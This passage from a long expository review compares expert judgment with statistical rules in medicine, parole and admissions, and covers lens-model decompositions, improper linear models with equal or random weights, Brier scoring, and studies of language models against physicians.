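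Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies of prognosis. The median AUC was 0.73 for statistical models and 0.71 for clinicians, a trivial difference given that the middle half of the studies ranged from 0.62 to 0.81 for both. Of the 124 comparisons of discrimination, drawn from 29 studies, 31 favored the models, 35 favored the clinicians and 58 showed no significant difference.

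The share of ties is almost the same as in Grove's meta-analysis, 47 percent against 48, but experts won 28 percent of these medical comparisons and 6 percent of Grove's studies. Grove's team counted each study once and asked whether the gap was large, while Colunga-Lozano and colleagues counted several comparisons from one study and asked whether the gap was statistically significant. A large gap in a small study may not be statistically significant, but this cannot easily explain the change from 63 statistical wins and 8 expert wins to 31 and 35.

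Only four studies compared calibration, and models did better in all of them. This advantage could matter a great deal in practice, because a doctor who estimates a 10 percent risk of death at 30 percent may recommend the wrong treatment.

### Thresholds

Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences they saw arose because doctors and rules use different thresholds for classifying a patient as sick. Their largest study compared doctors' judgment with the PERC rule, a checklist, in assessing whether 8,138 emergency patients might have a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. About 69 of every 1,000 patients had one. The doctors cleared about 670 of every 1,000 and missed about 20 embolisms. PERC clears a patient only if no item on the list is present, so it cleared about 240 and missed about three. Using PERC would find about 17 more embolisms per 1,000 patients but require investigating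 about 430 more patients.

A rough calculation can separate the placing of the line from the skill of ranking patients. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a method identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Assume that the method gives each patient a suspicion score, and that the scores of sick and healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is then

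*d* = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the line raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount, so *d* does not change. The AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ converts a position back into a share.

For PERC, with a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 25 percent, *d* is 1.75 − 0.67, or 1.08. For the doctors, at 71 and 69 percent, it is 0.55 + 0.50, or 1.05. The doctors and the checklist were equally good at telling patients apart, and their results differed only because they drew the line in different places. The table also shows three of the widest gaps in the review.

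| Condition | Doctors: sensitivity / specificity | Rule: sensitivity / specificity | Doctors' implied AUC | Rule's implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 71% / 69% | 96% / 25% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Bacteria in the blood | 53% / 84% | 97% / 60% | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 76% / 89% | 62% / 72% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Head injury in children | 95% / 86% | 89% / 57% | 0.97 | 0.84 |

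The choice of threshold cannot explain the other three rows. The rule ranked patients much better than the doctors did in one row, and the doctors ranked them much better in the other two. The samples were small (only 36 patients had bacteria in the blood), so the exact values are uncertain. The threshold cannot explain the near-tie on prognosis either, because the AUC does not depend on it.

Doctors may also use a different threshold for ordering tests in a study than on an ordinary shift. In one ankle study, doctors thought that 38 percent of patients needed an X-ray, while the Ottawa ankle rules called for X-rays in 76 percent. The doctors look far more efficient in this comparison, but they probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so saying no carried no risk. Sanders and colleagues contrast this with a randomized trial in which emergency physicians using their own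 judgment ordered X-rays for 99.6 percent of patients, while the rules led to X-rays for 79 percent.

### New hospitals, old rules and weak studies

A rule can lose accuracy when a hospital with different patients adopts it. The Wells score, a points system for pulmonary embolism, appears in several of the studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed. At the same cut-off, its implied AUC ranges from 0.52, barely better than chance, in a 2000 study of inpatients and outpatients to 0.80 in a 2013 study of emergency patients. The doctors' implied AUC was also much lower in the 2000 study, at 0.60 compared with 0.85 in the 2013 study. Some groups of patients are harder to diagnose by either method, so using the rule in a new setting can explain only part of its poor result in the 2000 study.

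Rules also go out of date as treatment improves. Calibration should suffer first, as with Burgess's parole tables, which came to overstate the risk. But the prognostic models were better calibrated than the clinicians. With only four studies, this does not prove that the models were up to date, but it does not support the idea that outdated rules explain the doctors' good results.

The quality of the medical studies is poor. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of their 41 studies at high risk of bias, and Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of their 31 at high or unclear risk in at least two of four areas. In most of the diagnostic studies, researchers worked out the rule's result afterward from the records, often without stating whether they already knew who had the disease. Sanders and colleagues expect that to favor the rule. The ankle doctors, on the other hand, had the advantage of answering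 without consequences. Better studies could therefore move the result in either direction. So far, nobody has shown that rules are generally more accurate than doctors at the tasks these reviews cover.

### What only the doctor sees

Extra information did not help experts much in the older literature, but the extra information a doctor has may be unusually good. A college counselor's interview adds hobbies and a general impression to a record that already includes four years of grades. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is gray and struggling to breathe, which may be more informative than anything on a short checklist. The intensive care studies described earlier fit this account, since doctors who had examined the patient predicted better than a score, while those who had only a written summary predicted worse.

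The Wells score includes a doctor's opinion on whether another diagnosis is less likely than an embolism, so the score partly depends on the clinical judgment it is being compared with. In a 2005 study that Sanders and colleagues include, that opinion alone had a sensitivity of 54 percent and a specificity of 76 percent, compared with 59 and 78 percent for the full score at its higher cut-off. By the same bell-curve calculation, adding the rest of the score to the doctor's opinion raises the implied AUC only from 0.72 to 0.76.

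In 33 of the 46 comparisons, doctors in the diagnostic studies also filled in a structured form before or while making their judgment, and the form could include the rule's own cues. Such a form reminds a busy doctor what to check, and Sanders and colleagues suspect that it improves accuracy. If so, doctors working without one may be less accurate than those in the studies.

Sometimes the rule has the better information. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* reports a study in Iran that tested emergency medicine residents against several scores for predicting death in hospital. One score, mSOFA, did better than the residents, but it used laboratory results that they had not seen when they made their forecasts. The residents had met the patients and knew their medical histories, which the scores could not take into account.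 The study therefore cannot show whether the residents or the score would make better use of the same facts.

### Language models against physicians

When doctors are compared with language models, both usually read the same written case, so the doctors lose the advantage of seeing the patient. Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 such studies in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, covering 4,762 cases, 19 models and at least 193 clinicians. The accuracy of each study's best model in naming the main diagnosis ranged from 25 to 97.8 percent. The reviewers count 20 studies in which the clinicians were more accurate and 10 in which the model was, but they print 33.7 percent beside the 20, although 20 of 30 is 66.7 percent.

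That score is already out of date, because 20 of the studies tested GPT-4 and 14 tested GPT-3.5, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since. Shan and colleagues also rated 20 of the 30 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the cases already had known diagnoses. Fourteen studies used small sets of cases, and 11 took some or all of their cases from published reports, which may have been in a model's training data along with the diagnoses. None of the studies used a model to diagnose patients in real time.

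A 2026 study, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support*, found no significant difference between any of nine language models and any group of physicians on questions about diagnosing and treating breast cancer. Attending physicians averaged 2.81 points, while the models ranged from 2.35 to 3, and ChatGPT-4o mini scored 3 on every question. If 3 was the maximum, the questions were too easy to separate the best models from the best doctors. The models tested were also well behind the newest ones by the time the results appeared.

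It is not obvious whether a language model's predictions count as clinical or mechanical. Grove and Meehl counted a computer program as mechanical if its predictions were precisely reproducible. A language model meets that test only under certain conditions. It normally chooses each word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so the same case can get different diagnoses on different runs. The answer can also change if the question is reworded or the developer updates the model. Only three of the 30 studies reported the temperature. Only 18 gave the model's version or the date of use, so another researcher could not know which model to run again for the other 12.

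A language model would not be an actuarial rule like Burgess's table even if it always gave the same answer. It learns mainly from text, including doctors' writing about their cases, and developers do not usually fit it to the recorded outcomes of a defined group of patients. When it estimates a patient's risk of death at 20 percent, that number may not come from a table of past patients. But a hospital can test such estimates by fixing the model's version, the question and the temperature setting, running the model on 1,000 old files, and counting how many of the patients given a 20 percent risk died.

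## Statistical models of the experts themselves

The comparisons so far show how often experts predicted worse than rules, but not where the experts went wrong. A counselor might give too much weight to a student's hobbies, or might have sensible weights but apply them differently when tired. Researchers can separate these two faults by fitting a formula to the expert's judgments. The formula can also make predictions in the expert's place, and in many studies it has been more accurate than the expert.

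### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to seeing an outcome through a lens made of cues. Suppose a counselor predicts the grades of 100 freshmen from their school rank, test score and rated motivation. Once the grades are in, a researcher can fit two weighted sums of these cues to the same 100 files. The first comes as close as possible to the grades the students earned, which makes it the best linear rule for these cues. The second comes as close as possible to the counselor's predictions. It is a model of the judge, and the researcher can build it without knowing the grades.

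An equation from 1964 uses the two formulas to break the counselor's validity, here called achievement, into parts:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re, the predictability of the outcome, is the correlation between the best linear rule's predictions and the actual grades. It is low when the cues have little to do with grades. Rs, the counselor's consistency, is the correlation between the predictions of the model of the counselor and the counselor's actual predictions. It falls if the counselor gives different forecasts for identical files. G, the match of weights, is the correlation between the predictions of the best linear rule and those of the model of the counselor. It equals 1 if the counselor's weights are proportional to the best ones.

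C measures the counselor's valid insight beyond the formula. It is the correlation between how far students' grades differ from the best linear rule's predictions and how far the counselor's ratings differ from those predicted by the model of the judge. C is positive if students whom the counselor rates higher than the model predicts also tend to earn better grades than the rule predicts. The two square roots measure how much each formula leaves unexplained, and so how much C can affect the counselor's accuracy.

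If G, Re and Rs are all 0.8 for a counselor and C is zero, the counselor's validity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1 and validity rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The best linear rule also has the right weights, and its validity is 0.80. Inconsistency therefore lowers the counselor's validity by 0.13, and wrong weights lower it by another 0.16. These amounts depend on which fault the researcher removes first. If the counselor adopted the best weights but stayed equally inconsistent, validity would rise by 0.13, and perfect consistency would then add 0.16. Each fault reduces validity by a fifth of what it would be without that fault. Because of the limits of the cues themselves, no weighted sum of them can raise validity above 0.80.

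A model of the judge can be less accurate than the judge, because it also discards any valid insight that does not fit a weighted sum. In the example, the counselor would outperform the model if C × 0.6 × 0.6 exceeded the 0.13 lost to inconsistency, which requires a C above about 0.36.

### Clinicians and their models

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) traces the idea of modeling a judge to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, who wanted to know "what is on the corn judge's mind." Psychologists later called the method bootstrapping, a name that statisticians use for an unrelated technique.

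Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed modeling the judgments of experts who rarely learn how their cases turn out. His example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who judges from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. Boredom, fatigue and distraction add random error to such judgments, and this error can only lower their validity. A formula fitted to the psychologist's past ratings would keep the weights the psychologist usually gives each piece of information and remove the random error.

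Testing this required a task with known outcomes, so Goldberg went back to telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their MMPI scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 MMPI scores to the ratings. The psychologists' average validity was 0.28 and their models' was 0.31. Dawes writes that 26 of the 29 models did better than the psychologist they were fitted to, but Goldberg's table shows 25. No psychologist outperformed their model by more than about 0.01.

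Goldberg's averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Re, 0.77 for Rs and 0.08 for C. Perfect consistency raised the typical model's validity by about 0.07, but losing the psychologist's insight lowered it by about 0.05, so the net gain was small. The psychologists apparently did see some of the patterns that Meehl had expected them to find, but this helped their accuracy less than their inconsistency hurt it. The reverse was true in one group of 181 patients, where C was 0.19 and the psychologists' average validity was 0.20, compared with 0.13 for their models.

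The models also worked on new cases. When Goldberg built them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were more accurate than the psychologists in 72 percent of comparisons. But a model needs enough judgments to learn from. In a hospital sample of 200, the models' average advantage was 0.05 when he built and tested them on every case, and 0.01 when he built them from only 33 cases and tested them on the others.

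Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modeling a typical one. The average rating had a validity of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a model of that average. Averaging largely cancels individual raters' random errors but keeps the insight they share. But it requires all 29 to rate every patient, whereas a model takes up no one's time once it is built.

Wrong weights reduced these psychologists' accuracy more than inconsistency did. The typical model's 0.31 was still well below the best linear rule's 0.46 and the 0.44 of Goldberg's simple sum of five scales.

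### Students, committees and loan officers

Nancy Wiggins and Eileen Kohen obtained a much larger gain in 1971. They asked psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois to predict other students' first-year graduate grades from ten facts about each, such as test scores, college grades and peer ratings. Every judge's model was more accurate than the judge. The table compares this study with three others that Dawes summarizes. The last column gives the validity, on new cases, of a rule fitted to outcomes.

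| Prediction | Average judge | Average model of the judge | Rule fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings (Oregon admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Applying the Illinois students' own weights consistently closed most of the gap between their accuracy and the rule's. Their weights must have been fairly good, but they applied them erratically. They were amateurs at predicting grades, though, so experienced admissions officers may not be similarly erratic. The Oregon committee was doing real admissions work, but its 0.19 comes from only 23 students, too few to distinguish it from 0.25.

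A model can do better than the judge even when the true relationship is known not to be a weighted sum. In a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size, shape and grayness, and learned the correct answer after each estimate. The experimenters set the value by the formula

*ij* + *jk* + *ik*

where *i*, *j* and *k* stand for the three features. The importance of size therefore depended on the other two features, which a weighted sum cannot represent. The participants' estimates still had a validity of only 0.84, compared with 0.89 for weighted sums fitted to those estimates.

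Libby's 1976 study of bankruptcy at first looked like an exception. Using five financial ratios, the 43 loan officers correctly classified an average of 44.4 of the 60 firms, while the models of their judgments averaged 43.3, and 77 percent of the officers were more accurate than their models. Goldberg then pointed out that many of the ratios were badly skewed. If most firms have assets worth one to three times their liabilities but one firm has 40 times, a loan officer may regard anything above five as equally safe. A weighted sum must treat 40 as far safer than five, and that one firm can distort the fitted weight. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios to reduce the skew and refitted the models, 72 percent of the models were more accurate than the officers.

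Goldberg's reversal of Libby's result is fair in one respect, because anyone can see that the ratios are skewed without knowing which firms failed. But Goldberg rescaled the ratios after Libby had published, and the original difference was about one firm in 60. The study gives neither side much support, though it does show that a model of the judge depends on someone coding the cues sensibly.

### When the judge's weights are wrong

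A model of a judge reproduces the judge's consistent mistakes. The clearest case is Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, in which three pathologists rated nine features of biopsy slides from 193 patients, all of whom later died. A formula made better use of these ratings than the pathologists did. According to Dawes, the correlations between the pathologists' overall ratings and survival time were all virtually zero, and some were in the wrong direction.

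Modeling the pathologists would not have helped. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) put the average gain from replacing the pathologists with models of their judgments at −0.01. Since the features had some validity and the models had almost none, G must have been close to zero, meaning that the weights the pathologists gave the features had almost nothing to do with survival. Better weights would have required data on how long patients lived.

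The comparison is slightly unfair to the pathologists, who rated the severity of the disease on the slide rather than predicting survival. Severity is a natural guide to survival, but the pathologists might have weighed the features differently if they had been asked to predict how many months a patient would live.

### The pooled results

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected lens-model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks, but the table gives averages from the 2007 version.

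| Judges | Tasks | G | Re | Rs | C | Judge's validity | Model's validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The overall averages are almost the same as in the worked example, but they come mainly from novices in laboratories. In most of the tasks, participants worked with two or three cues and could learn as they went.

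Models helped experts very little. Karelaia and Hogarth put the average gain in validity at 0.01 for experts and 0.11 for novices. The experts were inconsistent too, which by the equation lowered their validity by roughly 0.09. But their C of 0.17 added about 0.06, so insight that the models lacked made up for most of the loss. Wrong weights were the bigger problem. The best linear rule had an average validity of 0.74 on the experts' tasks, compared with about 0.50 for their models. The true gap is probably smaller, because researchers usually calculate the rule's validity, Re, without cross-validation. In the Illinois study, for instance, it was 0.69 on the cases used to fit the rule and 0.57 on new ones.

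Kaufmann and Wittmann obtained similar results from 52 tasks, after leaving out studies in which judges received feedback. The average gain from using a model was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the gain for experts is not distinguishable from zero. They report that the models did better in 42 of the tasks, but their own list of results has the model ahead in 35, tied with the judge in 6 and behind in 11.

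Correcting for measurement error raises the models' average gain from 0.07 to 0.23 and makes it larger for experts than for novices. The corrected figures estimate what the studies would have found with error-free measurements. Practitioners don't have such measurements, so the uncorrected figures are a better guide to practice.

Experts and novices mostly performed different tasks, so the difference between them may be due partly to the tasks. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, only one of their studies tested both groups on the same problems. In that study, four weather forecasters, two of them students, predicted temperature and rainfall, and the models had no advantage in any of the four tasks.

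### Consistency without good weights

If inconsistency lowers an expert's accuracy enough, a rule with arbitrary but fixed weights could predict better than the expert. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had found some evidence for this in 1974, when random weights with the correct signs did about as well as models of the judge. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested the idea on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' job performance.

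A computer drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5, scored every candidate with them, and repeated this 10,000 times. In a second simulation it drew new weights for each candidate, so two people with identical ratings could get different totals. The fixed random weights reliably predicted performance better than the psychologists did. In two of the three data sets, the psychologists' validity fell within the range produced by weights that changed with each candidate. In the third, it was at the low end of the range for fixed weights.

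Some of this inconsistency comes from differences between psychologists. Each set of data pooled the judgments of 23 to 30 assessors, who rated an average of about 8 to 14 candidates each. If one assessor cared most about leadership and another about communication, the pooled ratings would look inconsistent even if each assessor had been perfectly consistent. The effect on the companies is the same, since a candidate's rating would depend on who gave it. But the remedy might be to have assessors agree on their weights rather than to help each one be more consistent. The random rules also used the psychologists' ratings of the seven qualities, so the result is evidence only against how the psychologists combined those ratings.

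### Cues that nobody recorded

A lens-model study can include only the cues that a researcher has recorded. Anything else that a doctor notices at the bedside is missing from both the best linear rule and the model of the doctor, so its value can appear only in C, the correlation between the two models' residuals. In many studies it cannot appear at all, because the judges see only a written profile of each person.

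In the tasks Karelaia and Hogarth collected, C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave participants the values of the cues and 0.13 when participants had to work them out for themselves. The models' advantage was 0.10 when the values were given and 0.05 when they were not. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that people who had to find their own cues were also using information the researchers had left out.

The low overall average for C is weak evidence that experts have little to add, because many of the experimental papers reported no value for C and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero. That is reasonable for an artificial task, where the experimenter knows that the cues contain everything relevant, but it lowers the average. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of about 0.08 and drops the term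 from its analysis as too small to matter. For the experts in the 2007 data, C was twice as large and nearly canceled the benefit of consistency.

Rs has a related weakness, because it measures how well a weighted sum fits the judgments. Suppose a doctor always treats a fever as alarming in patients with a low white cell count and as minor in everyone else. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this pattern, so Rs will be below 1 even though the doctor is perfectly consistent. A researcher can check for consistency by including some files twice. If the doctor gives the same answer both times and Rs is still low, the doctor is following a pattern that the weighted sum does not capture, and the researcher needs the patients' outcomes to tell whether the pattern is any good.

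## Why simple rules are hard to beat

A formula always gives the same answer for the same file, and this consistency accounts for part of its advantage over experts. The way researchers score predictions and the arithmetic of weighted sums also help explain why formulas as crude as Burgess's and Wittman's did well.

### Scoring by averages

As with Allport's delinquents, the best single forecast for people with identical files is the group's own rate. The squared-gap score from that example is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Take ten parolees with the same recorded facts, of whom seven will reoffend. Saying 0.7 for every man gives an average score of

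(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

Saying 1 for every man gives 0.30.

Recht's general proof covers other ways of scoring too. Let S(*p*, 1) be the score for prediction *p* when the outcome occurs and S(*p*, 0) the score when it does not. Sort all the cases into groups with identical recorded facts, and let *q* be the share of a group in which the outcome occurs. The group's average score is then

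*q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0)

The overall average weights these group averages by group size, so a forecaster can choose the best *p* for each group separately. For a fixed scoring method, the best *p* depends only on the group's *q*. If the score counts correct yes-or-no predictions, the best policy for the ten parolees is to predict that all of them will reoffend, which is right seven times. A board that tried to pick out the seven without further information would be right 5.8 times on average.

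Inconsistency makes the Brier score worse. Suppose a psychiatrist gives a probability of 0.5 for half of these men and 0.9 for the other half, for reasons unrelated to what they later do. The average forecast is still 0.7, but the expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

An expert can score below 0.21 only by using information outside the recorded facts to tell the men apart. If an interview separated five men who would all reoffend from five of whom only two would, forecasts of 1 for the first group and 0.4 for the second would lower the score to 0.12. Recht's proof requires the same prediction for everyone with the same recorded facts, so it applies only to experts who have no useful information beyond the file. Most experts in the studies that Grove and Meehl collected did have extra information, and only data could show that they failed to benefit from it.

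Grove and Meehl also doubt that experts can do better by working out what drives a particular person, as Allport wanted. They argue that predicting from causes takes a fairly complete theory, access to the facts it requires, and accurate ways to measure them, and that no social science has any of the three. A parolee's future also depends on events nobody can foresee, such as losing a job. A psychiatrist who reasons from causes has to guess at such events, but the group's rate of seven in ten already includes their effects, because they also happened to the earlier parolees.

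### Conditions and objections

Recht assumes that there are only a few possible outcomes, that the relevant facts are recorded in machine-readable form, and that future cases will resemble past ones. If they don't, *q* for the old cases is a poor guide to *q* for the new ones. Recht points out that rules quickly lose accuracy as populations change, so technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. Grove and Meehl agree that a rule needs rechecking every few years, but they add that experts also learned their habits from past cases and can go out of date in the same way.

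Recht complains that comparisons of experts with statistical rules are rigged by the choice of problems as well as the scoring, because researchers chose problems with simple outcomes and machine-readable facts. He calls the effect of the scoring "metrical determinism", meaning the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

Meehl still scored predictions by averages because other people can judge whether to trust a clinician's exceptions only by counting how often those exceptions turn out to be right. Grove and Meehl give the example of a patient who asks how often a risky operation works. The doctor replies that the patient is unique and should not want to be "a mere statistic". Few patients would accept that answer, even though they will have the operation only once.

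Recht still objects that the person affected cares more about their own result than about the average, and that a judge or family doctor may consider benefits that the score leaves out. The second objection is stronger. If a parole board values mercy and the score counts only new crimes, the most accurate rule may not lead to the best decisions. But this is a reason to change the board's goal, and the board would still need good forecasts to achieve it.

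In practice, a board has to estimate *q*. Estimating it from ten earlier cases adds 0.021 to the expected Brier score when *q* is 0.7. That increase is small, but ten identical cases are hard to find. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 different combinations, as Grove and Meehl note, and Burgess's 21 factors produce more than two million. With only 3,000 men, he could not have looked up the violation rate for each combination. He needed a rule that pooled information from men whose files differed, so he added up points for each man.

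### Equal weights in graduate admissions

An improper linear model is a weighted sum of cues whose weights were not fitted to outcomes. The weights may be intuitive, random or equal. Dawes gives an example from his own department at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the faculty rated 111 psychology graduate students who had been admitted between 1964 and 1967 and were either still in the program or had dropped out for academic reasons. The scale ran from 1, for students who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding students. Dawes tried to predict the ratings from three facts in the application file: the student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), college grades, and how selective the college was.

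The admissions committee's ratings had a validity of 0.19. A regression, which weights the cues to fit outcomes, had a validity of 0.38 when Dawes fitted it to half the students and tested it on new ones. Adding the three standardized cues with equal weight gave a validity of 0.48.

The committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed over the years. With so few students, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The study also included only students the committee had admitted, so it cannot show how well the committee screened out weak applicants. The comparison between equal and fitted weights does not depend on the committee's ratings and is more informative, but each half of the sample had only about 55 students, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.48 may be partly due to chance.

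Cues must be standardized before they are added. Dawes describes one applicant with a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would give 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades would hardly count. Suppose applicants average 650 on the GRE with a standard deviation of 80, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first applicant is 1.25 standard deviations above average on the test and 0.8 below on grades, for a total of 0.45. The second is 0.38 above on the test and 0.8 above on grades, for a total of 1.18, and ranks higher.

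A dean dismissed this kind of result, telling Dawes that the rule's correlation was only about 0.4 and the committee's 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16 percent of the variation is better than explaining 4 percent, and that the dean had no reason to assume anyone could predict the rest. Much of a career depends on things no application can reveal, such as whether the student later joins a research group that falls apart.

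Dawes also used an improper model, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting, to predict happiness in marriage. In data from 42 Missouri couples, only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The difference correlated at 0.40 with happiness among 27 people in Oregon and at 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. Keeping count may have influenced how participants saw their marriages, and one decided to get a divorce after seeing the numbers. The Texas figure may therefore be too high, because the couples there rated their happiness after keeping count.

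### Random weights

In 1971 Dawes, like Goldberg, argued that models of judges succeed because they consistently apply the judges' own sound principles. He withdrew this explanation a year later, writing "I was wrong." In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) describes asking a research assistant to build rules with random weights. The assistant first arranged every cue so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome. For each cue he then drew a number from a bell curve centered on zero and used it as the weight, ignoring any minus sign. He built 10,000 such rules for each prediction task.

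Dawes and Corrigan published the results in 1974. The table gives average validities for the judges, their models and the random rules. The fitted weights come from a regression tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
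| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did at least as well as the average judge in all five rows. They did better than the models of the judges in three rows and worse in two, so the judges' weights contained little useful knowledge beyond the direction of each cue. The Illinois students' weights did fairly well when a formula applied them consistently, but almost any positive weights would have done as well.

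Equal weights did better than fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow a comparison. But two of those rows cover the same 90 students and the same grades, so there are only three data sets, and equal weights did better in two of them.

Few of the individual judges Dawes describes did better than simple rules, so the averages hide few outstanding ones. He reports that only five of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights at telling psychosis from neurosis, and none did better than fitted weights. No Illinois or Oregon student predicted grades better than equal weights did. In Libby's bankruptcy study, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 loan officers did better. The ratio would be somewhat less accurate on other firms if Dawes chose it as the best of the five ratios after seeing the results.

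### The arithmetic of adding cues

A short formula gives the validity of an equally weighted sum. Suppose there are *M* standardized cues, each counted in the direction that predicts a higher outcome. Let *r* be their average validity and *c* the average correlation between pairs of cues. Each cue has a covariance with the standardized criterion equal to its validity, so the covariance of the sum with the criterion is *M* × *r*. The variance of the sum has a contribution of 1 from each cue and *c*, on average, from each of the *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs of different cues. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives

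validity = *M* × *r* / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1) × *c*)

With four cues, an average validity of 0.3 and an average intercorrelation of 0.2, this is

4 × 0.3 / √(4 + 12 × 0.2) = 1.2 / 2.53 ≈ 0.47

Each cue alone would account for 9 percent of the variation in outcomes, and their sum accounts for about 22 percent. Adding the cues accumulates some shared information about the outcome and partly cancels their separate errors.

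Cues that overlap less are more useful together. If the four cues were uncorrelated, the validity of the sum would be 0.60, and with an intercorrelation of 0.5 it would be only 0.38. Each added cue helps less than the one before. The sum of ten cues like the original four would have a validity of 0.57, and adding more could never raise it above 0.67.

The same arithmetic explains why equal weights beat random ones in every row of the table. Averaging all the random rules produces an equally weighted sum, because the random variation in their weights cancels out. For many uncorrelated cues, weights drawn the way Dawes's assistant drew them should keep about 80 percent of the validity of equal weights. In the table they kept 81 to 88 percent.

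In 1972 Dawes said he planned to study how weak a cue must be before adding it at full weight does harm. In the example of four cues, by the formula, a fifth cue with the same intercorrelation of 0.2 raises the validity of the sum only if its own validity is above about 0.22. A fifth cue with a validity of 0.1 would lower it from 0.47 to 0.43. A regression with plenty of data could avoid this loss by giving the weak cue hardly any weight, so the choice of cues matters more when the weights are equal.

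### How little wrong weights cost

Most errors in the weights change the ranking of cases surprisingly little. Suppose the best rule for two uncorrelated cues is 2*X* + *Y*, and someone uses *X* + 2*Y* instead. The totals from the two rules still correlate at 0.80, and the mistaken rule keeps 80 percent of the best rule's validity. Equal weights keep 95 percent. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, which is common when both measure something like academic ability, the mistaken rule keeps 93 percent and equal weights keep 98 percent.

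In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to put a general limit on the loss from using equal weights. If the cues are uncorrelated, a weight that is off by *e* reduces the share of variation in outcomes that the rule explains by *e*². Suppose the correct weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and the rule uses 0.5 for all of them. Wainer calculated an average loss of 1/96 of the variation per cue, or about 1 percent. He added up the squared errors over the interval but did not divide by its width of 0.5, which would have given the correct figure of 1/48, or about 2 percent.

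The importance of a 2 percent loss depends on how much the cues explain. With weights between 0.25 and 0.75, the best rule explains about 27 percent of the variation per cue, and equal weights lose less than a tenth of that. Three such cues would explain about 81 percent, far more than any rule for predicting grades or crime has explained. Wainer adds that the result holds for any interval of the same width. For weights between 0 and 0.5, the best rule explains about 8 percent per cue, and equal weights lose a quarter of that. The validity then falls by about 13 percent, for example from 0.50 to 0.43. This loss is still modest, but it is larger than Wainer's phrase "almost no loss in accuracy" suggests.

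### Too few cases to fit the weights

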